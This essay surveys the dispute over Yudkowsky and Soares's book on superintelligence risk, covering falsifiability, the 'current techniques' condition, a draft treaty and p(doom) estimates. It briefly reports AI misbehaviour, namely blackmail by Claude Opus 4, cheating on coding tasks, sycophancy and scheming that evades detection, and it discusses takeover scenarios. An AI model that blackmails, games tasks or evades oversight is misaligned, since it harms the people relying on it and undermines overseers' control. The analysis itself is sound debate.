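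Nobody has seen a full nuclear war, but people can forecast a good deal about one because they have studied bombs, fires and the atmosphere separately. Barnett and colleagues accept this and say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. But they want the theory behind the book's forecast to make predictions that people can check on today's systems. Otherwise, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". In the chapter on why AI systems would acquire the wrong goals, they counted roughly 800 words of fictional dialogue and more than 1,400 words of stories about an invented company, but found effectively no research results.

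Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is in the online supplement. They list six kinds of misbehaviour in existing systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. They write that one would expect this if training produces "alien drives", but not if making AI nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human, so the list better fits a theory of human-like drives. They may be right that the drives aren't alien, but the list still counts against the idea that companies reliably get the behaviour they train for. As a commenter on their essay pointed out, a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would also be dangerous.

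In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discount an AI's friendliness because its makers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues also object to this, replying that one could explain away anybody's kindness the same way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

An observation changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how likely it is under each. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with alien drives would behave well in 95 percent of conversations and a truly friendly one in 99 percent. One good conversation then multiplies the odds of alien drives by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A hundred independent conversations would cut the odds about sixtyfold. But conversations with the same model are not independent, because a model that has learned to sound friendly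 will do so in nearly all of them. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that friendly talk is weak evidence. It is still some evidence, though, because if blackmail raises the probability of their theory, the absence of blackmail must lower it at least slightly.

Bensinger has a better reply, although he was answering MacAskill. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests on a general who can't yet seize power won't reliably show what he will do once he can. If AI is like this, everyone should expect weak systems to behave well whether or not the theory is true. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line between AI that can't seize power and AI that can. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world, and they expect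 a long middle period in which people can notice and fix problems.

Bensinger's reply protects the theory from refutation by early tests, but if those tests reveal so little, they can't do much to support it either. Nearly all of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence then has to come from abstract argument. That would be a legitimate basis for alarm, but readers should know that the alarm rests on it. Kraus's milder verdict, that the thesis remains unproven, seems about right to me as a description of the public case.

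In his piece, Bensinger notes that optimists who expect AI to help solve alignment can say "maybe next year" forever. He asks them what result would convince them that the approach isn't working, and whether that result would come early enough for governments to act. An optimist who can't answer holds a belief that is no easier to test than the book's.

Barnett and colleagues go too far when they liken the book to theology, because researchers can test some steps in its argument. In the newsletter Changing Lanes, a critical *Book Review* had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it in 2026, he noted a new Anthropic report suggesting that this might be starting to happen. Models asked to grade transcripts judged them positively about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative judgment would get the transcript's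 author "punished", but 3 percent of the time when told that a positive judgment would. This is some evidence that models act on preferences, though a wish to spare someone from punishment looks more human than alien.

### What a lay reader cannot supply

The worried critics can argue that the book misleads newcomers without accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of lying. If a surgeon sincerely recommends an operation but doesn't mention that many of her colleagues would wait, everything she says may be true, yet her patient still leaves with a false picture. Another surgeon would know to ask about alternatives, but the patient doesn't. Similarly, Shlegeris can notice the step missing from the book and supply his own answer to it, but someone who first heard of alignment last week cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore owe that reader more help than they owe Shlegeris, even though he is the one who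 raised the objection.

Readers can also come away with a conclusion that the book never states. A *Book Review* on the blog Bayesian Investor doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares would explicitly say that a long shutdown is humanity's only hope, but suggests that the book often sounds that way and may nudge people into believing it.

The quarrel over MacAskill's review shows how easily a sincere writer can mislead even experts by leaving out context. The review did not mention that MacAskill wants the world to be able to slow AI down, and Bensinger concluded from it that he was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". The review called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger thought that might be a polite way to describe a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Shlegeris considered this reading very unfair. MacAskill protested that Bensinger had misunderstood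 him, but was somewhat sympathetic to the complaint, since many readers wouldn't know his broader views. The duty to mention important context therefore falls on the book's critics too.

Omissions can also hurt the authors' own side. One worried forum user said the usual counterarguments didn't persuade him, but often only because he knew replies that, as far as he remembered, the book omitted or covered too briefly. A newcomer convinced by the book doesn't have those replies, so the first competent opponent she meets may shake her confidence more than it should.

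The standard defence is that every popular book has to leave things out. Someone replying to a critical review in the newsletter Transformer said that it is hard to address everything in 233 pages, and that the online resources go into far more detail. Soares similarly told Shlegeris that there are a great many hopes to answer, that most of them start from assumptions unlike Shlegeris's, and that he was writing mainly for newcomers. Shlegeris admits he has no idea whether the book answers the right objections for that audience. A beginner who wonders why nobody can just unplug the machine would gain little from a chapter on automated alignment research.

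I find this convincing as a defence of what the authors chose to answer at length, but less so for what they didn't mention. Answering the best counterargument might take a chapter, but one sentence would be enough to tell readers that some equally frightened researchers disagree about a particular step. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours did something like this for its popular video about the book. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page accompanying the video, links to MacAskill's review and the essay by Barnett and colleagues, and explains where the nonprofit's version of the Sable story departs from the original. As with the book's supplement, the weakness is that viewers have to visit a separate page, but those who do can read the critics in their own words.

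### A sound book, a true title and a right policy

Much of this dispute is confusing because people who say they disagree with "the book" reject different claims. In a short post, *The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* (2025), Ihor Kendiukhov separates three: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that AI development should be shut down. He thinks critics often find fault with the arguments and then treat the title and the policy as refuted too. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a policy can be wise even if the disaster it guards against is far from certain. He asks critics to explain why rejecting one claim leads them to reject another.

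Shlegeris likes most of the arguments in the book's first two parts, has some sympathy for the title if it includes the condition, and prefers smaller policy steps. Mowshowitz accepts the title with a "probably" in it but doesn't endorse everything the authors want governments to do. Nanda objects to the authors' confidence in the title. Soares tells such people that they should be saying all this has to stop. That is a claim about policy, and they can agree with it and still keep their criticism. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, go straight from the weakness of the evidence to the conclusion that the book is a poor guide for public policy. That conclusion needs a further argument about the downsides of a shutdown and how much risk is tolerable when the evidence is poor.

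Kendiukhov overreaches in places. He says the title would hold even if more than 95 percent of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because humanity would still have to solve many hard, independent problems at once under severe time pressure. But this is also an argument, and critics dispute both the independence of the problems and the shortage of time. Someone who rejects nearly all of the book's arguments hasn't proved the title false, but has little reason left to believe it. A serious chance of extinction doesn't settle the policy question either. MacAskill warned in his review that a badly run halt to AI development could let laggards catch up with the leading companies, leaving more competitors in the race if work resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

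The dispute over caveats should include a fourth question, which Kendiukhov does not ask: whether the book gives its readers a fair idea of how sure to be. A person could accept the arguments, the title and the policy and still answer no. Arnold mostly answers yes. Aella, a writer who backs the book, has compared its reviewers to scientists who hear a warning about an approaching asteroid and complain that it is actually 20 percent slower than the warning said. Her joke works against reviewers who accept that the asteroid will hit, but many of the book's critics think it might miss, and they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't told the public this.

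Shlegeris and Bensinger came close to agreement in a private exchange that Bensinger later published. Bensinger said that MIRI cares overwhelmingly more about whether people see the situation as crazy, the companies as irresponsible and a slowdown as desirable in principle than about whether the risk is "more like 20-50%" or something worse. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims matter most for decisions, but said that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to put a much stronger claim at the centre of the book, so reviewers could reasonably respond to it. Bensinger accepted this and asked critics to emphasise the shared claims as well. His ranking supports Nanda's complaint, because it implies that the case for slowing down doesn't depend on the near-certainty of the thesis sentence. Duleba's reason for stating the full message is that nothing less would move people to drastic action. This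 is a judgement about persuasion, and it could be correct even if the policy makes sense at much lower odds.

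## Does "anything remotely like current techniques" change the claim?

The book's title omits the condition about techniques and understanding. How much this matters depends on what the condition excludes and how likely the field is to have moved beyond current techniques and understanding by the time anyone can build a superintelligence. People who share most of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry argued about both points in the comments under Arnold's post, *The title is reasonable*.

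### What the condition excludes

The book describes modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted", a phrase Kraus quotes. Arnold thinks "current techniques" means this whole way of making AI. On his reading, the condition holds as long as developers depend on opaque training and can't make even a decently confident guess about how powerful the next system will be or how it will handle unusual cases. A new network design would still meet the condition if its developers had to train the system and see what came out.

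Arnold then lists several hopes that he considers compatible with the thesis sentence. Some people expect interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, to advance until developers can predict how the next model will behave. He doubts this will happen fast enough, but people who expect it can still accept the thesis, because they are predicting that its condition will no longer hold. Others trust at least one company to stop before a training run that it can't handle. They may oppose the demand for a shutdown and still agree about what would happen if the run went ahead.

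Someone can consistently expect AI techniques to improve and still agree that building superintelligence with current ones would kill everyone. It is harder to say how much the techniques would have to change before the claim no longer applied. Arnold admits that the book is "slightly unclear" about what it means by current techniques, and calls this a fair complaint. In a footnote he says that if people survive because they learned useful things in advance, he wouldn't count what they knew as anywhere near our current understanding.

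That footnote makes the thesis hard to test. If a company builds a superintelligence and everyone dies, the thesis was right. If everyone lives because the company had learned enough, the thesis is still right, because its condition didn't hold. Only survival by luck could count against it. The thesis makes a real prediction only if people can check whether the condition holds before they know the outcome. Arnold's other test, whether developers can forecast a new model's powers and behaviour before they train it, would work reasonably well for this.

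Arnold said in the comments that more interpretability progress at the current rate fairly clearly wouldn't be a big enough change by the book's standards. The book's argument about training is also broad. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes its conclusion that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never argue for their stated thesis, because so little of their case is specific to current techniques. He suggests replacing it with a thesis about any AI that is orders of magnitude better than humans. He calls this much weaker, but it is stronger in one respect, since it applies whatever methods the builders use. The line he quotes fits Arnold's reading quite well, because it covers every kind of training and leaves out only an AI that somebody designs piece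 by piece.

Arnold's sorting of critics doesn't fit every critic. He guessed that Nanda disagreed with the title because Nanda expected understanding to improve. Nanda replied that he wasn't assuming any major progress in interpretability, his own field, and that it would be suspicious if he, who has a reason to be biased in its favour, were the only one who thought it would save us. He disputes the near-certainty of the conditional claim.

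### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt thinks Arnold's reading is too generous to the book. He calls it a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a narrow claim when challenged and relies on a broader one the rest of the time. The narrow claim is that everyone would die if somebody scaled today's methods directly to superintelligence without understanding AI any better. The broad one is that, on the current trajectory, everyone will die if superintelligence arrives without a miracle or a long pause (for example, more than 15 years). Greenblatt thinks Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend the broad claim.

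He doesn't expect the situation in the narrow claim to arise. He thinks that before anyone builds a superintelligence, there will probably be huge numbers of AI systems that can do research but aren't superintelligent. Their work would change both AI methods and the understanding of AI. He finds it "totally" plausible that humans will already have lost control by then, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely or that the book argues for it convincingly. Shlegeris said this was much closer to his own objection than the one Soares had attributed to critics.

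A commenter called Vaniver asked why it helps to say that future techniques will be different, if current ones look lethal and future ones might be worse. Greenblatt had already granted that the new methods might be no safer. His hope comes from the other half of the condition, understanding. He wrote that earlier AI systems could develop much better alignment techniques themselves if they were well aligned and reasoned sensibly. Vaniver replied that solving the alignment problem would of course remove it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would surely agree.

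Greenblatt answered that his plan starts with an easier task. He wants to align systems that are just capable enough to replace human researchers and let those systems align their successors. He wouldn't call that first step a solution to alignment, just as he wouldn't say alignment had been solved because Claude Opus 4 was helpful and wasn't plotting a takeover.

Talk of changed methods tends to hide a disagreement about slightly superhuman AI. In another comment, Greenblatt says he hopes to align such AI with "iterative and prosaic methods within roughly the current paradigm", so it would still come from something like current techniques. It might also count as superintelligent, because the book's definition, as Greenblatt noticed, could include weaker systems than he had in mind. If it does, the thesis sentence implies that it will kill everyone, and he disagrees with that sentence even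 with the condition attached. Shlegeris has a related doubt about the title, even with the condition added. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he finds the arguments much stronger for wildly intelligent AI than for barely superhuman AI.

Arnold conceded that his own phrasing was "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish", though not very, and that people could reasonably disagree about how different the techniques and understanding would have to be. He thought this was important enough to add to his post. Ben Pace, another commenter, defended the book. He said that in a classic motte-and-bailey, someone argues that there is probably some kind of god and then makes extreme demands about other people's sex lives and money. He argued that the claim about current techniques is much closer to the policy it supports, because most people don't know that today's methods are dangerous and would happily approve a giant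 training run. Pace accepted the point when someone noted that Greenblatt had explained why the narrow claim was unrepresentative in this case. But he was right that the narrow claim is worth knowing. The charge of motte-and-bailey is fair mainly because readers have trouble telling which of the two claims Yudkowsky and Soares want them to accept.

### How much AI research could change

Greenblatt asked whether the thesis sentence would still apply after a million AI systems, all somewhat smarter than a human, had each spent 100 years working on alignment. It would be odd to call the result "the present understanding of AI". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work out of such systems without first substantially slowing AI development. Greenblatt disagreed with "very unlikely", but said he hadn't analysed the question properly and expected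 to end up thinking the risk was higher.

Greenblatt's more detailed estimate used over 100,000 AI systems working for 20 years each, or some two million years of work. Habryka noticed that this was about 50 times less than the hundred million years the first figure had implied. Greenblatt explained that he had meant the larger number as an example of a clear break with present understanding, and the smaller one as perhaps his best guess at how much work would remove most of the risk. He also described his modelling as "pretty shitty". Habryka found the smaller figure easier to believe but still disagreed. Neither number is much help in predicting the future, but the exchange shows that even a well-informed critic had little analysis behind his expectation that understanding would change enough.

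Techniques could also change faster than understanding improves. Greenblatt thinks researchers get better feedback from trying to make AI more capable than from studying scheming, because a scheming AI will try to avoid detection. Shah expected that difference to shrink a good deal once AI systems were doing the research. He pointed out that some alignment work, including much of interpretability, doesn't require studying a scheming AI.

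Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons to expect present understanding to persist. *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, the supplement's page for chapter 11, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions that the printed chapter answers. According to Kraus, the chapter's answer is that AI might help researchers see problems inside a model, but seeing them wouldn't fix them, and an AI able to find the fix would already be too dangerous to trust. Soares told Shlegeris much the same, adding that he doubts humans can tell when alignment research is on the right track. He acknowledged that if there is one story about how the situation might improve, there may be many more. That would support the view that the future has a much better chance than it would if "ChatGPT-6 was all it took".

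On Arnold's reading, the frontier models of late 2026 still meet the condition, because companies still make them through opaque training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a treaty proposal from MIRI's technical governance team, notes, still accurately, that researchers can sometimes identify features in a model's weights but that its deeper workings remain opaque to them.

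Reason's reviewer argues that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are "crafted, not grown". That is true of some of the software around a model, such as the code that connects it to a web browser, but much of an agent's goal-directed behaviour comes from training.

Scher and colleagues point to models that improve by doing more computation while they answer, and treat them as an early sign that the methods behind AI progress may be shifting. They also mention that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial share of their code, so the process that Greenblatt expects to transform the field has begun. It hasn't yet produced a frontier model that people understand the way they understand a bridge. The condition therefore holds now, but for the claim to apply, it must still hold when someone builds a superintelligence. That is more likely if it happens soon.

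### Working out the overall risk

A little arithmetic shows what the condition does to the title. Assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. Let *a* be the probability that everyone dies if the condition holds, *b* the probability if it doesn't, and *q* the probability that it holds. The overall risk is then

*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.40. If *q* is 0.9, the overall risk is 0.855 + 0.04, or about 0.90. If *q* is 0.3, it is 0.285 + 0.28, or about 0.57. The title leaves out the condition about techniques, so it is a claim about the overall risk. Two people who agree completely about the thesis sentence could therefore differ by about 33 percentage points on the title. Someone who puts *q* at 0.9 might find the title a bit blunt, while someone who puts it at 0.3 would think it badly overstated.

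The thesis sentence is only about *a*. With *a* at 0.95 and *q* at 0.3, the overall risk could be anywhere from 28.5 to 98.5 percent, depending on *b*. To get from the thesis to the title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show either that *q* is close to 1 or that *b* is nearly as high as *a*.

Shlegeris describes the same two routes in words. One assumes that superintelligence will arrive in a world very similar to today's, perhaps because it comes soon or because weaker AI has little effect in the meantime. He used to argue this way, about five years before he reviewed the book. The other, which he thinks the book relies on, assumes that changes in the meantime won't improve the odds. If they don't, the condition hardly matters. With *b* at 0.90, lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the overall risk by only three percentage points.

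Vaniver's objection also fits into the formula. The condition fails if either techniques or understanding changes enough, so *b* is an average over very different futures. Suppose the risk stays at 0.95 when only the techniques change, and falls to 0.20 when understanding improves greatly. For *b* to be 0.40, understanding would have to improve in nearly three-quarters of the futures where the condition fails. If it improved in only a third of them, *b* would be 0.70, and with *q* at 0.3 the overall risk would be about 0.78. Greenblatt predicts that AI will enter a totally different paradigm, but that alone does little to lower the risk estimate. He also needs to predict that people, or AI systems they can trust, will understand the new paradigm better than anyone understands the present one.

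### What a worldwide halt requires

The conditional claim is a good reason not to build superintelligence with today's methods and knowledge. It doesn't establish that governments need to halt AI development, because researchers might acquire the missing knowledge before anyone can build superintelligence. An argument from the claim to a halt also needs the premise that researchers probably won't acquire that knowledge in time, or that the danger will stay high even if they do.

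Scher and colleagues quote the condition in the first sentence of their introduction, ask what people should do "if that's the case", and later openly add their view that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence. They say they won't fully defend this view, but they offer as some evidence that developers haven't managed to stop users from getting round their models' restrictions or to stop the models from cheating on tasks. Both problems should be far easier than aligning a superintelligence.

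Their main argument for a treaty needs much less. They write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments act against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Anyone who accepts this doesn't need to know the exact value of *q*. Even on a very hopeful view, with *q* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.05, the overall risk is 14 percent if *a* is 0.95. The advocate still has to show that a halt would reduce the risk more than the alternatives would, and that its drawbacks would be tolerable. Scher and colleagues concede that these include lost benefits from AI and some new opportunities for authoritarian governments.

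Bensinger made a similar case to MacAskill in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident that several claims are all true, which leaves a double-digit chance that racing to build superintelligence will ruin the world. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin. He added that someone could consistently believe that the risk is 10 percent and that only a global moratorium could reduce it, but he didn't know anyone who did. Scher and colleagues come close, because they call preventing superintelligence "the only acceptable solution" and argue that a 10 percent risk would justify it, but their own estimate is presumably higher, given what they believe about alignment.

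A halt can also be a way to make the thesis sentence's condition false. The treaty's restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in their field and there was an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Their knowledge would then no longer be "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", and the thesis sentence would not apply. Waiting until that point is a policy that follows naturally from the thesis.

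The draft treaty goes further than that. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for those above 10²², and restrict research into new AI algorithms. The restrictions could eventually cover alternatives to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind today's AI. This is partly because inspectors would enforce the treaty by tracking chips. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and a completely different method might need so little hardware that inspectors would miss it. That is a sensible reason to restrict such methods, but the thesis sentence doesn't support the restriction, because it makes no prediction about AI built in a completely different way.

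The treaty aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, so it would also rule out Greenblatt's plan. Scher and colleagues allow that using AI to solve alignment might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but they call it "an irresponsible gamble". A commenter under Shlegeris's review said he had never heard a remotely realistic story in which things turn out well without something like coordination to delay superintelligence for quite a while. If he is right, a low value of *b* already assumes a slowdown, so it would be a mistake to use that value to argue against one.

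### Who kept the condition

Many people will know the book's claim only from a blurb or a review. The table shows how eleven texts word it. One of them, a review in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares "are certain" that everyone will die if superintelligence is developed.

| Text | Current techniques | Present understanding | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, extract on the book's website | Yes | Yes | The full thesis sentence |
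| Kraus | Yes | Yes | The full thesis sentence |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Both conditions word for word |
| *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes | Yes | The full sentence, minus one "remotely" |
| Mowshowitz | Yes | No | Adds "anything like present conditions" |
| The Argument | Loosely | No | "if tech companies succeed at their current plans" |
| AI Frontiers | No | No | "the default outcome" |
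| Yudkowsky and Soares, blurb on the book's website | No | No | "sufficiently smart AIs" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, British publisher's page | No | No | "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" |
| Reason | No | No | "inevitably", twice |
| Publishers Weekly on Yudkowsky and Soares | No | No | "certain" |

This sample is small and includes no daily newspaper. The entries for The Argument, AI Frontiers and Publishers Weekly describe opening summaries, and the articles may be more precise further down. Even so, the condition began to disappear in the book's own publicity. On the American website, the blurb comes first and visitors have to scroll down to the thesis sentence. The publisher supplied the same closing line, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", for the book's entry in the WorldCat library catalogue. The British page has no extract and includes the line "the technology may be complex,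 but the facts are simple".

Mowshowitz added the condition to the title with a few words in square brackets, but he replaced the reference to understanding with "present conditions", much as Yudkowsky had done after his *TIME* article. AI Frontiers used "default outcome", a phrase close to the authors' own. This is a reasonable short form because it leaves room for exceptions, though it doesn't specify them.

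Reason's version is the most misleading. The reviewer quotes the book's assurance, "We do not mean that as hyperbole", but replaces the thesis sentence it refers to with his own summary, which uses "inevitably" twice. His readers therefore see Yudkowsky and Soares insisting on the literal truth of a claim they didn't make.

The writers who kept both halves of the condition generally used it in their own arguments. Kraus asks what will happen before the first superhuman AI, the forum reviewer objects that the book's argument doesn't match the condition, and Scher and colleagues base a policy on it. Short summaries probably omit it most often, since their writers only want to tell people what the book is about.

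Some of the book's supporters also seem to understand it as a claim about where AI is heading. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, is sceptical in his endorsement on the website that "the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". Emmett Shear, who briefly headed OpenAI, praises the book for showing that "our current path" is extremely dangerous. Both address the broad claim that Greenblatt thinks Yudkowsky and Soares intended, and their comments appear on the same page as the narrow claim.

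## Should the book have given probabilities?

Yudkowsky and Soares could have told readers how sure they are by giving a probability. In conversation, Yudkowsky has put the chance that AI would kill Kevin Roose at 99.5 percent. *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of Roose's September 2025 *New York Times* profile, opens with that figure.

Someone who means that figure literally must be at least that sure that nobody will stop the builders, leaving aside deaths from weaker AI. This fits badly with a book that calls the situation "not hopeless" and asks for a treaty. Roose paraphrases the remark in one sentence, so he may have left out a condition. Yudkowsky may also have become more hopeful since then, as his friends told Roose he had.

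Soares has used a comparison instead of a probability. According to RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, he calls it a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. This is also a forecast about timing, because it depends on AI becoming deadly within about eighteen years.

The book appears to give no percentage for its thesis, only comparisons such as the lottery ticket and the ice cube in the passage Quirk quotes. The website's questions about the opening chapter, If Anyone Builds It's *Introduction*, cover the authors' financial incentives and whether AI danger is just science fiction, but not how sure the authors are. Another page of the supplement, If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, collects other people's p(doom) figures, so a reader can find Geoffrey Hinton's estimate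 on the website more easily than Yudkowsky's. The page also cites a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of two big AI conferences, in which 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Yudkowsky's case against p(doom)

Yudkowsky told Roose in a later conversation, "Stop making up these numbers." A forum post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, reproduces his reasons from a thread on X. He wants a probability that depends on what people do. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes the same complaint about people whose p(doom) is low because they expect the world to stop in time. Their number sounds reassuring, but it depends on somebody acting on the warning.

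Yudkowsky also objects that people who give the same probability may understand the problem very differently. One person might say 50 percent because alignment looks easy but the companies look reckless, and another because alignment looks hopeless but a treaty looks likely. These two people would spend money on different things.

He calls such figures "pretty rough log-odds" and says he doesn't make himself think in those terms, because forcing intuitions into them may harm a person's mind. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so going from 1:1000 to 1:500 counts as the same gain as going from 1:1 to 2:1.) He adds that most people have never had the calibration training that would make their number mean much. He also thinks p(doom) has become a social badge, "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the factual questions that ought to come first.

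Another forum user told Yudkowsky that he had brought this on himself, because he had described humanity's chances in log-odds in his 2022 post about dying with dignity. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. The book's answer is a worldwide halt, but commenters on the post couldn't agree on what the question means. One asked whose policy it was, and why it had to be a single policy when several partial ones might work together. Another asked whether "prevent" meant getting the risk down to 50 percent, 10 percent or zero. Someone remembered Yudkowsky saying he would take any solution that got the risk to 50 percent or below, though they couldn't find the source. If that is what he means by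 "prevent", people still have to estimate a probability to answer his question.

Most of Yudkowsky's objections are to asking people for their p(doom) at parties and in interviews, and they apply much less to an author stating how confident he is in his own thesis. The book's thesis sentence already states its condition, the chapters explain the view behind it, and Yudkowsky, who built a movement around careful reasoning, can't claim to lack the training to give a probability. His worry that the numbers become badges is harder to dismiss. If the introduction had said 97 percent, many reviews would have focused on that number. Nanda declines to give interviewers a p(doom) for a similar reason, saying that the custom of asking for these numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

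### What a number makes visible

The person who posted Yudkowsky's thread dislikes the fixation on p(doom) but still prefers a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y percent", to "probably" or "very unlikely", since people don't mean the same thing by those words. One commenter thought it would be crazy, especially for somebody as opinionated as Yudkowsky, to talk about the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Elsewhere, the host of a debate show about AI doom granted that haggling over 30 or 70 percent would be pointless if everyone's estimate were between 10 and 90. But more than a third of his guests fell outside that range, some with figures like 0.1 percent, and nobody would have known how large the gap was if he hadn't asked.

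The best advertisement for numbers in this dispute comes from a review by the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. He multiplied five estimates. He gives a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30 percent chance that cleverer methods fail too, a 40 percent chance that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that it can then defeat humanity. The result is

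0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percent.

Harms considers this an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who break a disaster into stages tend to give each stage a middling probability, forget that there may be other routes to the disaster, and revise their views too little after imagining that the early stages went badly. For example, if ordinary training has already failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog thought, so he should also be less hopeful about the cleverer methods. If those methods fail 60 percent of the time instead of 30, and people fail to shut the AI down 60 percent of the time instead of 40, the overall probability of disaster triples to about 7.8 percent.

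Bentham's Bulldog answers that he took the earlier failures into account, and he points out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. Whoever is right, Harms could find the exact stages where they disagree because Bentham's Bulldog had written them down, but nobody can do this with the book's statement that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

### Belief and plausibility

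The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed a way to be explicit about doubt without relying on a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates it with a six-sided die that has three faces hidden. Of the visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Lohn uses "belief" for how strongly the evidence supports a star on the next roll, which is 1/6 because only one face certainly has a star. "Plausibility" is how far the evidence allows for a star. It is 4/6, since only two faces are certainly blank. Someone who judged by the visible faces alone would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance.

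An expert's opinion about AI can take the same form. Let *C* be the evidence for catastrophe, *N* the evidence against it and *I* the ignorance, with all three adding up to one. Belief is *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who says 25 percent might mean *C* = 0.25 and *N* = 0.75, with no ignorance, or *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003, with ignorance making up the other 0.996. The first opinion makes catastrophe fairly implausible. On the second, there is almost no evidence for or against catastrophe, so it remains highly plausible.

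The book's thesis can be treated the same way. A probability of 95 percent might come from *C* = 0.95 and *N* = 0.05, or from *C* = 0.019 and *N* = 0.001, with ignorance at 0.98. The second version is fragile, because if researchers learned enough to raise *N* to 0.019, the probability would drop to 50 percent. Barnett and colleagues in effect complain that *C* is small, so a bare percentage in the introduction would not have answered them.

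In Lohn's terms, the book's lottery is a die with every face visible. With superintelligence, some faces are hidden and people disagree about what is on them, so Yudkowsky and Soares need reasons beyond the lottery comparison for thinking that nearly all the hidden faces are lethal.

The method can produce widely varying results. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief falls to about 4 percent under one standard rule and 3 percent under another. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can estimate this risk properly,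 because extinction by AI is too unlike past events for statistics and there is no adequate theory to calculate it from. This objection would also apply to Lohn's numbers. But governments still have to choose a policy, and leaving AI companies alone also relies on a guess about the danger.

A popular book doesn't need the algebra to follow Lohn's advice, which is to ask, alongside the probability, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first question at length. A page on the second would probably have helped a lay reader more than a percentage.

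### Other people's numbers

PauseAI, a campaign group, keeps a list of p(doom) figures and warns that many lack a time horizon, which makes them hard to compare. The largest group on such lists is usually the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey. Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, gives their mean answer as about 14 percent, while PauseAI gives medians of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. The survey also records what researchers thought in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

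The table adds people from the dispute over the book, and a few others whose answers show how much depends on the question.

| Who | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, to Roose | 99.5% | AI killing Roose |
| Arnold | 60% | Everyone dying |
| Arnold | 80% | A catastrophe humanity can't recover from |
| Nanda | Above 20% | A level he finds easy to defend, not his own estimate |
| Hinton | Above 50%, stated as 10–20% | Existential risk from AI |
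| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential risk from AI, depending on the definition |
| Roose | 5–10% | "AI catastrophe", by his own account a rough feeling |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone |
| Bentham's Bulldog | About 8% | People using AI to do the same |
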